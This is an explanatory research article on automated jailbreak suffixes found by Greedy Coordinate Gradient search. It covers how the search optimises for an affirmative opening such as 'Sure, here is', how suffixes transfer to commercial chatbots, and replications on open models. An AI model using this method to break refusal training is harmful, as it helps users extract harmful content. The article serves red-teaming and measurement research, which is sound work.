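# Transfer of automated jailbreak suffixes across language model families

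## What a jailbreak suffix is and what "universal" can mean

A jailbreak suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader and found by automated search, that a user appends to a request to get a language model to comply instead of refusing. Research on these suffixes took its present form in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that suffixes found on freely downloadable models also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not inspect. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is the most frequently used of its family, according to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025). "Universal" in the 2023 title can mean at least three things, and a result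 that supports one may leave the others open.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and access

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on text scraped broadly from the web, a good deal of it objectionable, so at that stage it may well continue a harmful request with harmful text. Further training then makes refusals more probable. Zou and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the prevailing approach. Human annotators state which of several answers they prefer, developers train a separate "reward model" on those preferences, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without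 the separate reward model. A simpler method is to fine-tune the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) distinguishes models trained by RLHF or DPO from models trained by imitation alone, and how well suffixes work depends a good deal on this difference.

All of these methods make harmful answers less likely, but none guarantees that they are impossible. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture that any training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it will leave a model open to adversarial prompts.

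A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite its refusal training. Most early jailbreaks were handwritten. People invented scenarios that misled the model or told it to start its reply with "sure", which took patience and ingenuity. A suffix search automates this work by finding tokens to add after the user's request, which stays unchanged. Before the model receives this text, the chat software puts the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it and a marker for the model's turn after it, so an attacker controls only the text in between.

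How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and calculate how changing the input would change its output probabilities. The suffix search requires this kind of access, which researchers call white-box access. Other developers keep the weights private and offer their models only through a web page or programming interface that takes in text and returns text. Meade and colleagues left commercial models out of their main analysis because an operator might have patched a model against known suffixes without announcing it, and because outsiders do not know the system prompt or the filters that screen inputs and outputs. A refusal from a commercial chatbot may therefore come from something other than the model itself.

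An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights has to find a suffix on another model and hope that it works on this one too. The source model is the one that supplies the gradients, and several source models together form a source set. The target model is the one on which someone tries the finished suffix. Transfer means that the suffix succeeds on a target outside the source set.

### How the search works

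The search needs a goal that a computer can score. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the reply, an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The restatement keeps the reply on the subject; without it, a suffix that made the model agree to do something else would score just as well. Targeting one exact harmful text would be too narrow, because many different answers would satisfy a harmful request, and it would tie the suffix to that request.

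Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y for the affirmative opening. The loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that opening:

L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s)

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand, about 0.7 if the probability is one in two, and zero if the probability is one.

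Lowering this number is difficult because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't change a word slightly in the same sense, and trying every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix would take far too long. GCG therefore uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change under a very small change in the input, to estimate roughly, with little compute, which replacement tokens look promising at each position. The estimate is often wrong because swapping a whole token is a large change, so the search uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements, computes the true loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The loss doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the suffixes tend to read as gibberish, although Zou and colleagues noticed fragments in some of them that resembled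 an instruction. They described the method's components as mostly existing techniques and attributed its success to the way they combined them.

A suffix that lowers the loss for one request on one model may exploit accidents of both. To obtain a more general one, the search adds up the losses over a list of requests xᵢ and a source set of models m, and looks for the single suffix with the lowest total:

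total loss(s) = Σₘ Σᵢ Lₘ(xᵢ, s)

A token replacement that helps with one request but hurts ten others raises the total loss, so the search rejects it. The replacements it keeps should depend on something the requests and the models have in common.

For models, this expectation came from research on images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs against each of five image classifiers and tried the results on the other four. When any wrong label counted as success, the images misled the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, images made against a single network almost never produced that label on the others. Optimising against several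 networks at once made a large proportion of the targeted images transfer for the first time, including some to a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that an example that fools every model in a group is more likely to exploit something general, and so to fool another model. A jailbreak suffix resembles the targeted case because the search aims for a specific kind of opening to the model's reply, so using several source models looked like the natural choice in 2023.

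The argument supports only an expectation of transfer. The total loss has no term for a model outside the source set, so success on a new target depends on how closely that target resembles the sources. The sources have often been similar to each other. GCG can easily pool gradients only across models that divide text into tokens in the same way, and Zou and colleagues used different sizes of two related open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Meade and colleagues could not combine Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama 2 for the same reason. Success on several similar models is weaker evidence that a suffix will work on a different kind of model than success on a varied set would be. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports transfer rates between image classifiers from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source, target and dataset.

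### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under attack. Because some models answer some harmful requests even without an attack, Meade and colleagues report ΔASR, the ASR with the suffix minus the ASR without it, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose a model answers 2 of 25 harmful requests without a suffix and 9 of the same 25 with one. The attack success rate (ASR) rises from 8% to 36%, so the ΔASR is 28 percentage points. Reporting only the 36% would overstate the suffix's effect, because the model already answers some of the requests without it.

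With 25 requests, a single answer moves the ΔASR by 4 points. The ΔASR is a net figure, so 28 points could mean seven newly answered requests, or eight newly answered and one newly refused. If a suffix reduces the number of harmful answers from two to one, the ΔASR is 0, not −4, which slightly raises an average over several suffixes. In the grids where they plot transfer, Ball and colleagues instead handle the baseline by leaving out every request that the model answers without a suffix. In the example, that would remove two requests and, if the suffix leaves those two answers unchanged, give 7 out of 23, or 30%. Every version also depends on a judge, which is the rule, classifier or person that decides which responses count as harmful.

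### Three claims under one word

"Universal" can mean that a single suffix works for many requests on a given model. To test this, researchers search for a suffix using some requests and then try it on others. Zou and colleagues searched with 25 requests and tested on 100 new ones, and reported success on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each model had its own suffix, so these figures don't measure transfer between models.

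*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) finds that GCG suffixes vary widely in this kind of universality, and that a few generalise exceptionally well. Ball and colleagues, who call it intra-model transfer, optimised each suffix for a single request and tested it on the others. Some suffixes worked on a large share of the requests, and some requests were vulnerable to a large share of the suffixes, so a high success rate can be due as much to easy requests as to an effective suffix. Occasionally a suffix failed on the request it was optimised for but succeeded on others.

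A suffix is universal across models if it works on many models, including some outside the source set. Ball and colleagues call this kind of success inter-model transfer. Universality across models is a much stronger claim, and the one that matters for closed systems, because an attacker could do all the searching on open models.

One might also call the method universal if it finds a different working suffix for each model. GCG can run on any model of the standard transformer design whose weights are available, as Meade and colleagues note. Universality in this sense would make open models vulnerable, but it would give an attacker no direct way to attack a closed model, because the search cannot run there.

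The invented results below show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. One suffix, optimised on Model A with requests 1 and 2, is tested with four requests on four models. Without the suffix, every model refuses all four requests.

| Request | Model A (source) | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the search) | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| 2 (in the search) | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
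| 3 (new) | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| 4 (new) | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| ASR | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The suffix is universal across requests on Model A, as far as four requests can establish that. It is not universal across models, because it fails on every request for two of the three target models. If a fresh search on Model C produced another suffix that worked on all four requests, that would support the claim about the method, but the original suffix would still have failed there. Averaging over the three target models hides the differences between them. The suffix succeeds in 2 of 12 cases, or 17%, but its success rate is 50% on one model and zero on the other two.

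Column B also leaves open how much success on a model counts as "working" and how many models count as "many". Meade and colleagues set explicit thresholds. They call transfer consistent if a suffix from one source set transfers to a majority of the other models, and a method reliable if it yields good suffixes in a majority of its runs. They explicitly do not claim that suffixes able to jailbreak preference-optimised models cannot exist. A single striking example can show that such a suffix exists, but not that GCG can be counted on to find one.

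### Universal triggers before 2023

Both older senses of "universal" come from image research. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern that would change a classifier's label for most images, and called such a pattern universal because it did not depend on the image. They then tested each pattern on other networks and described the patterns as "doubly universal", across both images and networks, though only "to some extent". Their results support that qualification. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed the label of 78% of images on that network and 54% to 74% on five others, while the rate for a pattern computed on GoogLeNet fell from 79% to between 39% and 46%.

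Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the idea to text. They also used gradients, searching for short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever input followed, and minimised the average loss over a dataset of inputs. They wanted universal sequences because an attacker who finds one can give it to anyone, and the recipient needs neither skill nor access to the model's weights to use it. Three prepended words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%.

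Transfer was partial. In the reading comprehension tests, the trigger had to make a model give an answer the attacker had chosen. For "who" questions, a trigger from one source model succeeded 48% of the time on that model and 22%, 4% and 15% of the time on three others. Adding a second source model that differed from the first only in its random starting point lowered success on the original source to 34% but raised it to 29%, 7% and 34% on the three targets. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the triggers overfit somewhat to their source and that a second source helped, except on "why" questions. On "when" questions, however, the second source lowered success on one target from 31% to 25%.

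They also attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. They optimised a nonsensical string on the 117-million-parameter version, which then wrote explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples. With the same string, the 345-million-parameter version did so 58% of the time. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, later found that the string also worked on OPT-350M, a model from a different developer. They distinguished "input-agnostic" triggers from "model-agnostic" ones and claimed the latter only for some cases. GPT-2 and OPT-350M had no refusal training, so they were easier targets than a chatbot.

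Transfer between classifiers remained uneven. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used "universal" to mean that a trigger works on any input to one target classifier. It also tested whether triggers transferred between two sentiment classifiers, an LSTM and the newer BERT. Triggers made for the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones, while triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points. For text generators, Zou and colleagues cite work from earlier in 2023 in which about half of a set of three-token prompts optimised on GPT-2 also worked on a larger OpenAI model. The automatic searches of the time had mostly failed against chat models with refusal training, even with full access to the weights.

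## The 2023 experiment on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues published their transfer experiment on 27 July 2023 and revised the paper on 20 December. They tested four suffixes on eleven models whose gradients they had not used in the search, and five of these models were commercial. By the most generous count, the suffixes worked on 86.6% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Much of that spread reflects differences between the models, but several of the rates also depend on how many attempts the researchers allowed and which results they chose to report.

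### Requests, suffixes and targets

The requests came from AdvBench, a test collection that Zou and colleagues assembled for the paper. The part used here contains 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation. The researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored version of Vicuna and asked it for ten more.

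A model prompted in this way can easily repeat itself. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had adopted to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. If ten requests are variations on one theme, a suffix that works on one will probably work on the others, so a few hundred AdvBench requests are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

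Zou and colleagues ran three searches on the same 25 requests. Two used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B (7 and 13 billion parameters) as the source set and differed only in their random seed. The other added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B to that set. The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each search, then joined the three end to end to make a fourth, with no further search.

The researchers then tested the suffixes on 388 requests that the searches had not used. The open targets were Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, ChatGLM-6B, MPT-7B, Llama-2-Chat-7B and Stable-Vicuna. Stable-Vicuna is derived from Vicuna, a source model, so it is outside the source set only in a narrow sense.

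The results list the commercial models under short names. "GPT-3.5" was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and "GPT-4" was its gpt-4-0314 snapshot. "Claude-1" was Anthropic's claude-instant-1, "Claude-2" was its Claude 2, and "PaLM-2" was Google's PaLM 2. Only gpt-4-0314 has a date in its name. A company can replace the model behind an undated name, so the results for the other four are harder to tie to one fixed set of weights.

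For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers used settings meant to make the same input always produce the same answer. They kept PaLM-2's default settings, which pick tokens partly at random, because these had produced harmful completions more often. They therefore drew eight completions from PaLM-2 for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

A reply counted as harmful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. The attempt mattered more than its quality because models differ in how well they can write correct instructions, for example. Zou and colleagues noted that a person might have to judge whether a reply was really a refusal or an evasion.

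### Results on the open models

The success rate was close to 100% on several open models that were not used to optimise the suffixes. It was much lower on ChatGLM-6B, but still appreciable. Suffixes optimised only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on the larger Vicuna models, as expected for models trained in almost the same way.

The researchers also tried a handwritten control, which asked the model to start its reply with "Sure, here's". The control also succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pythia-12B, so a suffix could barely improve on it. The suffixes did much better than the control on the other open models.

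Zou and colleagues plot these rates in a bar chart but describe the bars inconsistently. According to the text, each bar is the highest rate among the three short suffixes, but according to the caption, it is the average over all the suffixes. The highest rate would be much higher than the average if one suffix succeeded far more often than the others.

### Results on the commercial models

The table lists the exact ASR, in percent, that Zou and colleagues reported for the commercial models over the 388 test requests.

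| Input | Source set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | none | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with "Sure, here's" | none | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes | Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
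| Any of the four suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 31 of the 388 requests (8.0%), GPT-3.5 answered 7, and the other three models answered none. The newer OpenAI model's higher baseline is odd, and may be due to the requests as much as to the model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a different collection of supposedly harmful requests. Some models had answered between 31% and 52% of these without an attack. They concluded that answering many of the requests would not violate the companies' rules under any reasonable reading.

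Asking the model to begin with "Sure, here's" raised the success rate to 13.1% on GPT-4 and 5.7% on GPT-3.5, but had no effect on the Claude models or PaLM-2. This is a useful control because the suffix search looks for text that produces the same kind of opening. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix succeeded 21 percentage points more often than asking for the opening, and 26.5 points more often than the request alone.

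The Vicuna suffixes worked on about a third of new requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, with rates between 31.7% and 34.5%. They failed almost completely on Anthropic's models, with 10 successes on Claude-1 and none on Claude-2. A suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B did far better on new requests to Vicuna-7B itself, succeeding on 98% of them. The transfer to commercial models was still remarkable for its time, because the researchers had no access to the models' weights and some of the models divide text into quite different tokens from Vicuna.

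Suffixes optimised on both the Vicuna and Guanaco models had a success rate of 37.6% on Claude-1, against 2.6% for those optimised on Vicuna alone. The rate was also 13 points higher on GPT-3.5, but about 5 points lower on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues attributed the gain on Claude-1 to the addition of the Guanaco models. That is plausible, but they ran this search only once. Two searches on the same source set can produce suffixes of quite different strength, so a single run can't separate the effect of the extra models from chance. One run is also too few to apply the reliability standard that Meade and colleagues later set.

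Joining the three short suffixes into one long one raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6%, the highest in the table for a single attempt with one fixed string. The long suffix did worse than the short ones on GPT-4 because, the researchers observed, GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification. The rate fell from 36.1% to 14.4% on PaLM-2 and hardly changed on Claude-1, where Zou and colleagues thought the Vicuna suffixes were of little use.

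Most people quote the last row, which gives the results for what the researchers called an ensemble. For each request, they tried the four suffixes in turn until one worked, and counted the request as a failure only if all four failed. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude-1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1%, or 8 requests, on Claude-2.

### The better of two suffixes

For the Vicuna row, Zou and colleagues tested both Vicuna suffixes on the 388 requests and reported the higher rate. They seem to have done this separately for each model, so the 34.3% for GPT-3.5 and the 34.5% for GPT-4 may come from different suffixes.

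Picking the higher of two rates exaggerates a little even when the suffixes are equally good. If both really worked on about 34% of such requests, a test on 388 unrelated requests would give each a measured rate with a standard error of

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 388) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. Taking the higher of the two would then add about 1.4 points on average, and less if the suffixes tend to succeed on the same requests. This is a small distortion.

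The missing lower rate matters more. The other Vicuna suffix may have worked on 33% of the requests or on 3%. If it worked on 33%, someone who repeated the search could expect to find a similar suffix. If it worked on only 3%, they might need several runs and a way to test each result on the target. Either way, the better suffix could fairly be called *universal* and *transferable*, but those words would fairly describe GCG's usual output only if the lower rate was 33%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that a single success rate from a jailbreak test is correct but incomplete without the spread over the variants that the researchers tried.

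### Any of four attempts

An any-of-four rate is at least as high as the rate of the best single suffix, and adding another suffix can't lower it. How much it rises depends on whether the suffixes succeed on different requests or the same ones.

The table allows a rough check. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of the requests, the suffix from four source models on 29.1% and the joined suffix on 24.2%. If these successes had fallen on the requests independently of one another, the share of requests on which at least one of the three worked would have been

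1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758) ≈ 65%,

and the other Vicuna suffix could only have added to it. The actual rate for all four was 46.9%. The suffixes must therefore have succeeded on many of the same requests, and more than half of the requests failed with every one of them. On Claude-1 the same calculation gives 63% against an actual 47.9%. Ball and colleagues later found the same pattern on open models. The 46.9% for GPT-4 may thus describe a set of easy requests at least as much as it describes the suffixes.

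There is still a good case for reporting the any-of-four rate, because a person who wants one particular harmful answer, and can recognise it, can try four times with almost no extra effort. For that person, 86.6% is a fair estimate of the chance of success on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Zou and colleagues presented the figure this way and stressed how few queries the attack needed.

The figure is misleading if it is read as the success rate of a suffix or compared with a rate based on one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" itself encourages this mistake. It sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but it is the share of requests for which researchers count the attack as successful, and the researchers in each study decide how many attempts to allow. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates based on different numbers of attempts to a medical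 trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The mistake can also make GCG look too weak. In one example, a rival method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, but the rival drew 392 answers for each request and GCG only one. In the 2023 table, the two baseline rows had one attempt per request with the OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the last row had up to four. The gap between 1.8% and 86.6% on GPT-3.5 therefore reflects both the suffixes and the extra attempts. The suffixes clearly account for most of it, because a single attempt with a single suffix reached 47.4%, and the joined suffix reached 79.6%.

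### Any of eight completions

The PaLM-2 column has a further allowance built in, because every attempt consisted of eight completions. If each completion has the same chance p of being harmful, and the completions are independent, the chance that at least one of K completions is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate how fast this grows: a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective. The suffix from four source models had a rate of 36.1% on PaLM-2. Working backwards from that figure with K = 8:

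1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.361

1 − p = 0.639^(1/8) ≈ 0.946

p ≈ 0.054

A chance of about 5.4% per completion would be enough to produce the reported 36.1%.

The 5.4% figure assumes that all requests are equally hard, which is unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues add the same caution to their illustration. If some requests are easier than others, the average chance per completion must be higher than 5.4%, because some of the extra completions go to requests that would have succeeded anyway. In the most uneven case, PaLM-2 would give a harmful answer every time for 36.1% of the requests and never for the rest. One completion would then do as well as eight, and the average would be 36.1%. So, if the completions for each request are independent, the average rate per completion is between 5.4% and 36.1%.

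The lower limit doesn't depend much on whether the completions were independent. Each of the 36.1% of requests that counted as successes had at least one harmful completion among its eight, so even without independence, at least one eighth of 36.1%, or 4.5%, of all completions must have been harmful.

The table's figures for PaLM-2 (36.1%) and Claude-1 (37.6%) are not directly comparable, because the Claude-1 figure rests on a single answer per request, while the PaLM-2 figure counts a success if any of up to eight completions worked. With one answer per request, the suffix might have worked on PaLM-2 as often as on Claude-1, or only about a seventh as often. In the last row, a request could have up to 32 chances, from four suffixes with eight completions each. The 66.0% rate counts a success if any of them worked, so it is compatible with an average chance per completion as low as 3.3%.

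Repeated sampling can also produce harmful answers without any suffix, so some of the suffix's apparent success may be due to repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, with settings that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, their judge marked at least one answer as harmful, though they noted that many of those requests were mild. On PaLM-2, the bare requests had a success rate of zero. If the bare requests also had eight completions each, repetition can't explain the 36.1% success rate, so the suffix did make harmful answers more likely.

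### Conflicting headline figures

Zou and colleagues give three different top rates for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4. Their overview of the results has 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while their table has 86.6% and 46.9%. They also give 84% for GPT-3.5.

Out of 388 requests, 87.9% is 341 and 86.6% is 336, a difference too small to matter. For GPT-4, the figures are 208 and 182, so the difference determines whether the attack worked on more or less than half of the requests. The paper's wording is also inconsistent. In one sentence the researchers describe the rate for GPT-4 as near 50%, which fits the table. In the summary that follows they claim over 50% on commercial models such as GPT-4, which fits only the figure from the overview.

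The overview and the table give different figures within the revised version, so changes between the July 2023 version and the revision can't fully explain the discrepancy. Numbers from an earlier run may have stayed in the text after a new run changed the table. Any such change would have affected only the OpenAI models, since the rates for PaLM-2 and Claude-2 are the same in both places. Zou and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The table is the better source to cite because it lists the models and the counting rule together with the rate.

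### The claims and the table

Zou and colleagues call their attacks universal and transferable in the paper's title. In the abstract, they report that they optimised a suffix on many requests and on two models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and that the resulting suffix could induce objectionable content in the public interfaces to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, as well as in several open models. Bard, Google's chatbot, ran on PaLM 2 at the time.

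One success on each system is enough to support this claim if it means only that the attack is possible. The table doesn't support the broader claim, which a reader could easily infer, that one string found on two small open models works on all the leading chatbots. The suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone worked on about a third of the requests for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, on 10 of 388 for Claude-1 and on none for Claude-2. Most of the success on Claude-1 came with the suffix that was also optimised on Guanaco, a model the abstract doesn't mention.

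The paper's screenshots of harmful answers from ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and Llama 2 have a similar limit. The suffixes printed with the ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 examples are all different, so they show that suffixes existed for several chatbots, not that one suffix worked on all of them. For the Claude 2 example, the researchers also had to play a word game with the chatbot before making the request, a step they had devised by hand. On GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and succeeded with nearly all of them. This shows how fragile the refusals were, but the suffix search was meant to replace such manual work.

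On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues claimed that the suffixes transferred to many commercial chatbots and named the same three as examples. All the sample answers came from GPT-3.5, the model with the highest success rate. The researchers disclosed that they had selected these examples and that the page showed fixed text, not live output.

The number of commercial models to which the attack transferred depends on the threshold for success. With the single suffix from four source models, attack success rates exceeded the baselines (ΔASR) by 45.6 points on GPT-3.5, 37.6 on Claude-1, 36.1 on PaLM-2 (with eight completions), 21.1 on GPT-4 and 1.8 on Claude-2. The suffix transferred to four of the five models if an increase of 20 points is enough, but to none if it must work on at least half of the requests. When any of the four suffixes may be used, the success rates on GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2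 exceed half. Zou and colleagues set no such threshold. They described their results as the first to show "reliable transfer" of automatically found jailbreaks over a wide range of models, and elsewhere, more cautiously, as non-trivial successes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" openly reports results that fit its claim poorly. Its overview and table both give the 2.1% success rate for Claude-2, and the researchers wrote that this model seemed more robust than the other commercial ones. They acknowledged that the suffixes' reliability varied from one request to another and called the reasons an important subject for future study. They also noted that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, with GPT-4's rate below GPT-3.5's and Claude-2's far below the rest. This trend counted against their expectation that automated attacks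 would keep defeating refusal training.

The trend for OpenAI's models is less clear than that summary suggests. With the Vicuna suffixes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same success rate, 34.5% and 34.3%, and a gap appears only after subtracting each model's baseline, which is higher for GPT-4. The gap is much wider for the suffix that also used Guanaco, and widest for the joined suffix, which GPT-4 often failed to understand. Such failures lower the success rate as refusals do, but they differ from recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

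Zou and colleagues warned that these comparisons might be misleading for two reasons. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which could have made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target, and a content filter in Claude's chat interface might have blocked some requests before they reached the model. The table doesn't show how much either factor mattered, because it covers only five commercial models from three companies, and Claude-2 differs from GPT-3.5 in age, developer and training.

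## Controlled replications on open models

With an open model, researchers know which weights produced an answer and exactly what text the model received. They knew neither for the commercial chatbots in the 2023 table, so Meade and colleagues tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models and released their results in April 2024. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), appeared in August 2025 in volume 13 of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It kept the main finding, that suffixes transfer inconsistently and hardly at all to preference-optimised models, and added two other attack methods and a closer comparison of training methods.

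### Thirteen models and 63 suffixes

Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation for safety: Google's Gemma (2B and 7B), Meta's Llama 2 chat models (7B and 13B) and Starling-7B (alpha and beta). The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B.

Meade and colleagues ran GCG on 21 source sets: twelve of the models individually (all but MPT), four extra models they had fine-tuned themselves, four same-family pairs, and the four-model set that Zou and colleagues had used. They ran three searches on each set, which gave 63 suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues had run three searches for their whole transfer experiment.

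Every search used the same 25 requests, drawn from the 50-request subset of AdvBench. The subset matters because 25 of the original AdvBench instructions contain the word "bomb". A search could run for up to 24 hours and stopped early if the loss fell far enough. The searches averaged about three and a half times as many steps as those of 2023, so too few steps can't explain weaker results.

The researchers tested the transfer of each suffix on the same 25 requests used in the search. This favours the suffix, because a failure on a new model can't be due to unfamiliar requests. The models generated the most probable token at each step and stopped after 64 tokens. Llama Guard, a classifier, labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The main measure was ΔASR, averaged over the three suffixes from each source set.

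### Reproducing the 2023 results

Before claiming that suffixes don't transfer, the researchers had to show that their own searches worked. They repeated part of the 2023 experiment on randomly chosen AdvBench requests and judged the responses by the original rule, which checks for typical refusal phrases. The table gives the ASR in percent for suffixes used on the model that produced them.

| Model | Requests | Zou and colleagues | Best of three suffixes | Mean of three (± standard deviation) |
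|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | in the search | 100.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 ± 13.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | new | 98.0 | 93.3 | 75.8 ± 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | in the search | 88.0 | 84.6 | 50.0 ± 30.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | new | 84.0 | 59.7 | 38.0 ± 19.8 |

(Some of the new percentages are impossible with exactly 25 search requests and 100 new ones, so the true counts must have differed from the description.)

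The best Vicuna suffix came close to the 2023 result, but the best Llama 2 suffix fell 24 points short on new requests. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of requests. Chance in the search must also contribute, because the three suffixes for each model shared the same requests and still differed widely. The 2023 table doesn't show the gap between the last two columns, because Zou and colleagues reported only the better of two Vicuna suffixes. Someone who runs the search once on Llama 2 should expect about 38%, although one of the three runs reached 60%.

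The researchers also repeated the transfer test with the source set of two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. They tried the suffixes on the 388 held-out requests from 2023 and reported the best of three for each model. Their success rates were similar to those of Zou and colleagues, but higher on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. Three of the four models in this comparison were in the source set, so only the MPT-7B result measured transfer.

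In the journal version, Meade and colleagues added Llama2-7B to the same test and found no transfer to it. Zou and colleagues had listed that model among their open targets but, as Meade and colleagues note there, reported no transfer result for it.

On this basis, Meade and colleagues called their findings "not contradictory" to those of 2023, and later attributed the different conclusions to the wider range of models. This may not be the full explanation, since their main experiment also changed the judge and used the mean instead of the best of three suffixes, and both changes could lower the rates. But the Llama 2 result supports it, because transfer still failed on that model with the 2023 judge, the 2023 requests and the best of three suffixes.

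### Results across the 13 models

Meade and colleagues began their main test with the source sets that had done well in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. Suffixes from two of the three sets transferred to some extent to MPT-7B. The Vicuna-only suffixes also transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but not to OpenChat-3.5-7B.

The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-beta. Because ΔASR is never negative, this means that none of the nine suffixes increased the number of harmful answers from any of these models. The mean was zero or close to zero on all six preference-optimised models.

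The researchers also searched for suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, in case Vicuna and Guanaco were the wrong sources for such targets. They used nine source sets, consisting of each of the six models alone and three same-family pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. Only the sets that contained Llama 2 models produced suffixes that worked on those models.

Suffixes generated on Llama2-7B did not transfer reliably to Llama2-13B, or vice versa, even though the two models share a developer, tokenizer and training recipe. Zou and colleagues had found nearly perfect transfer between sizes of Vicuna, but the Llama2 results show that suffixes do not always transfer reliably between models in the same family.

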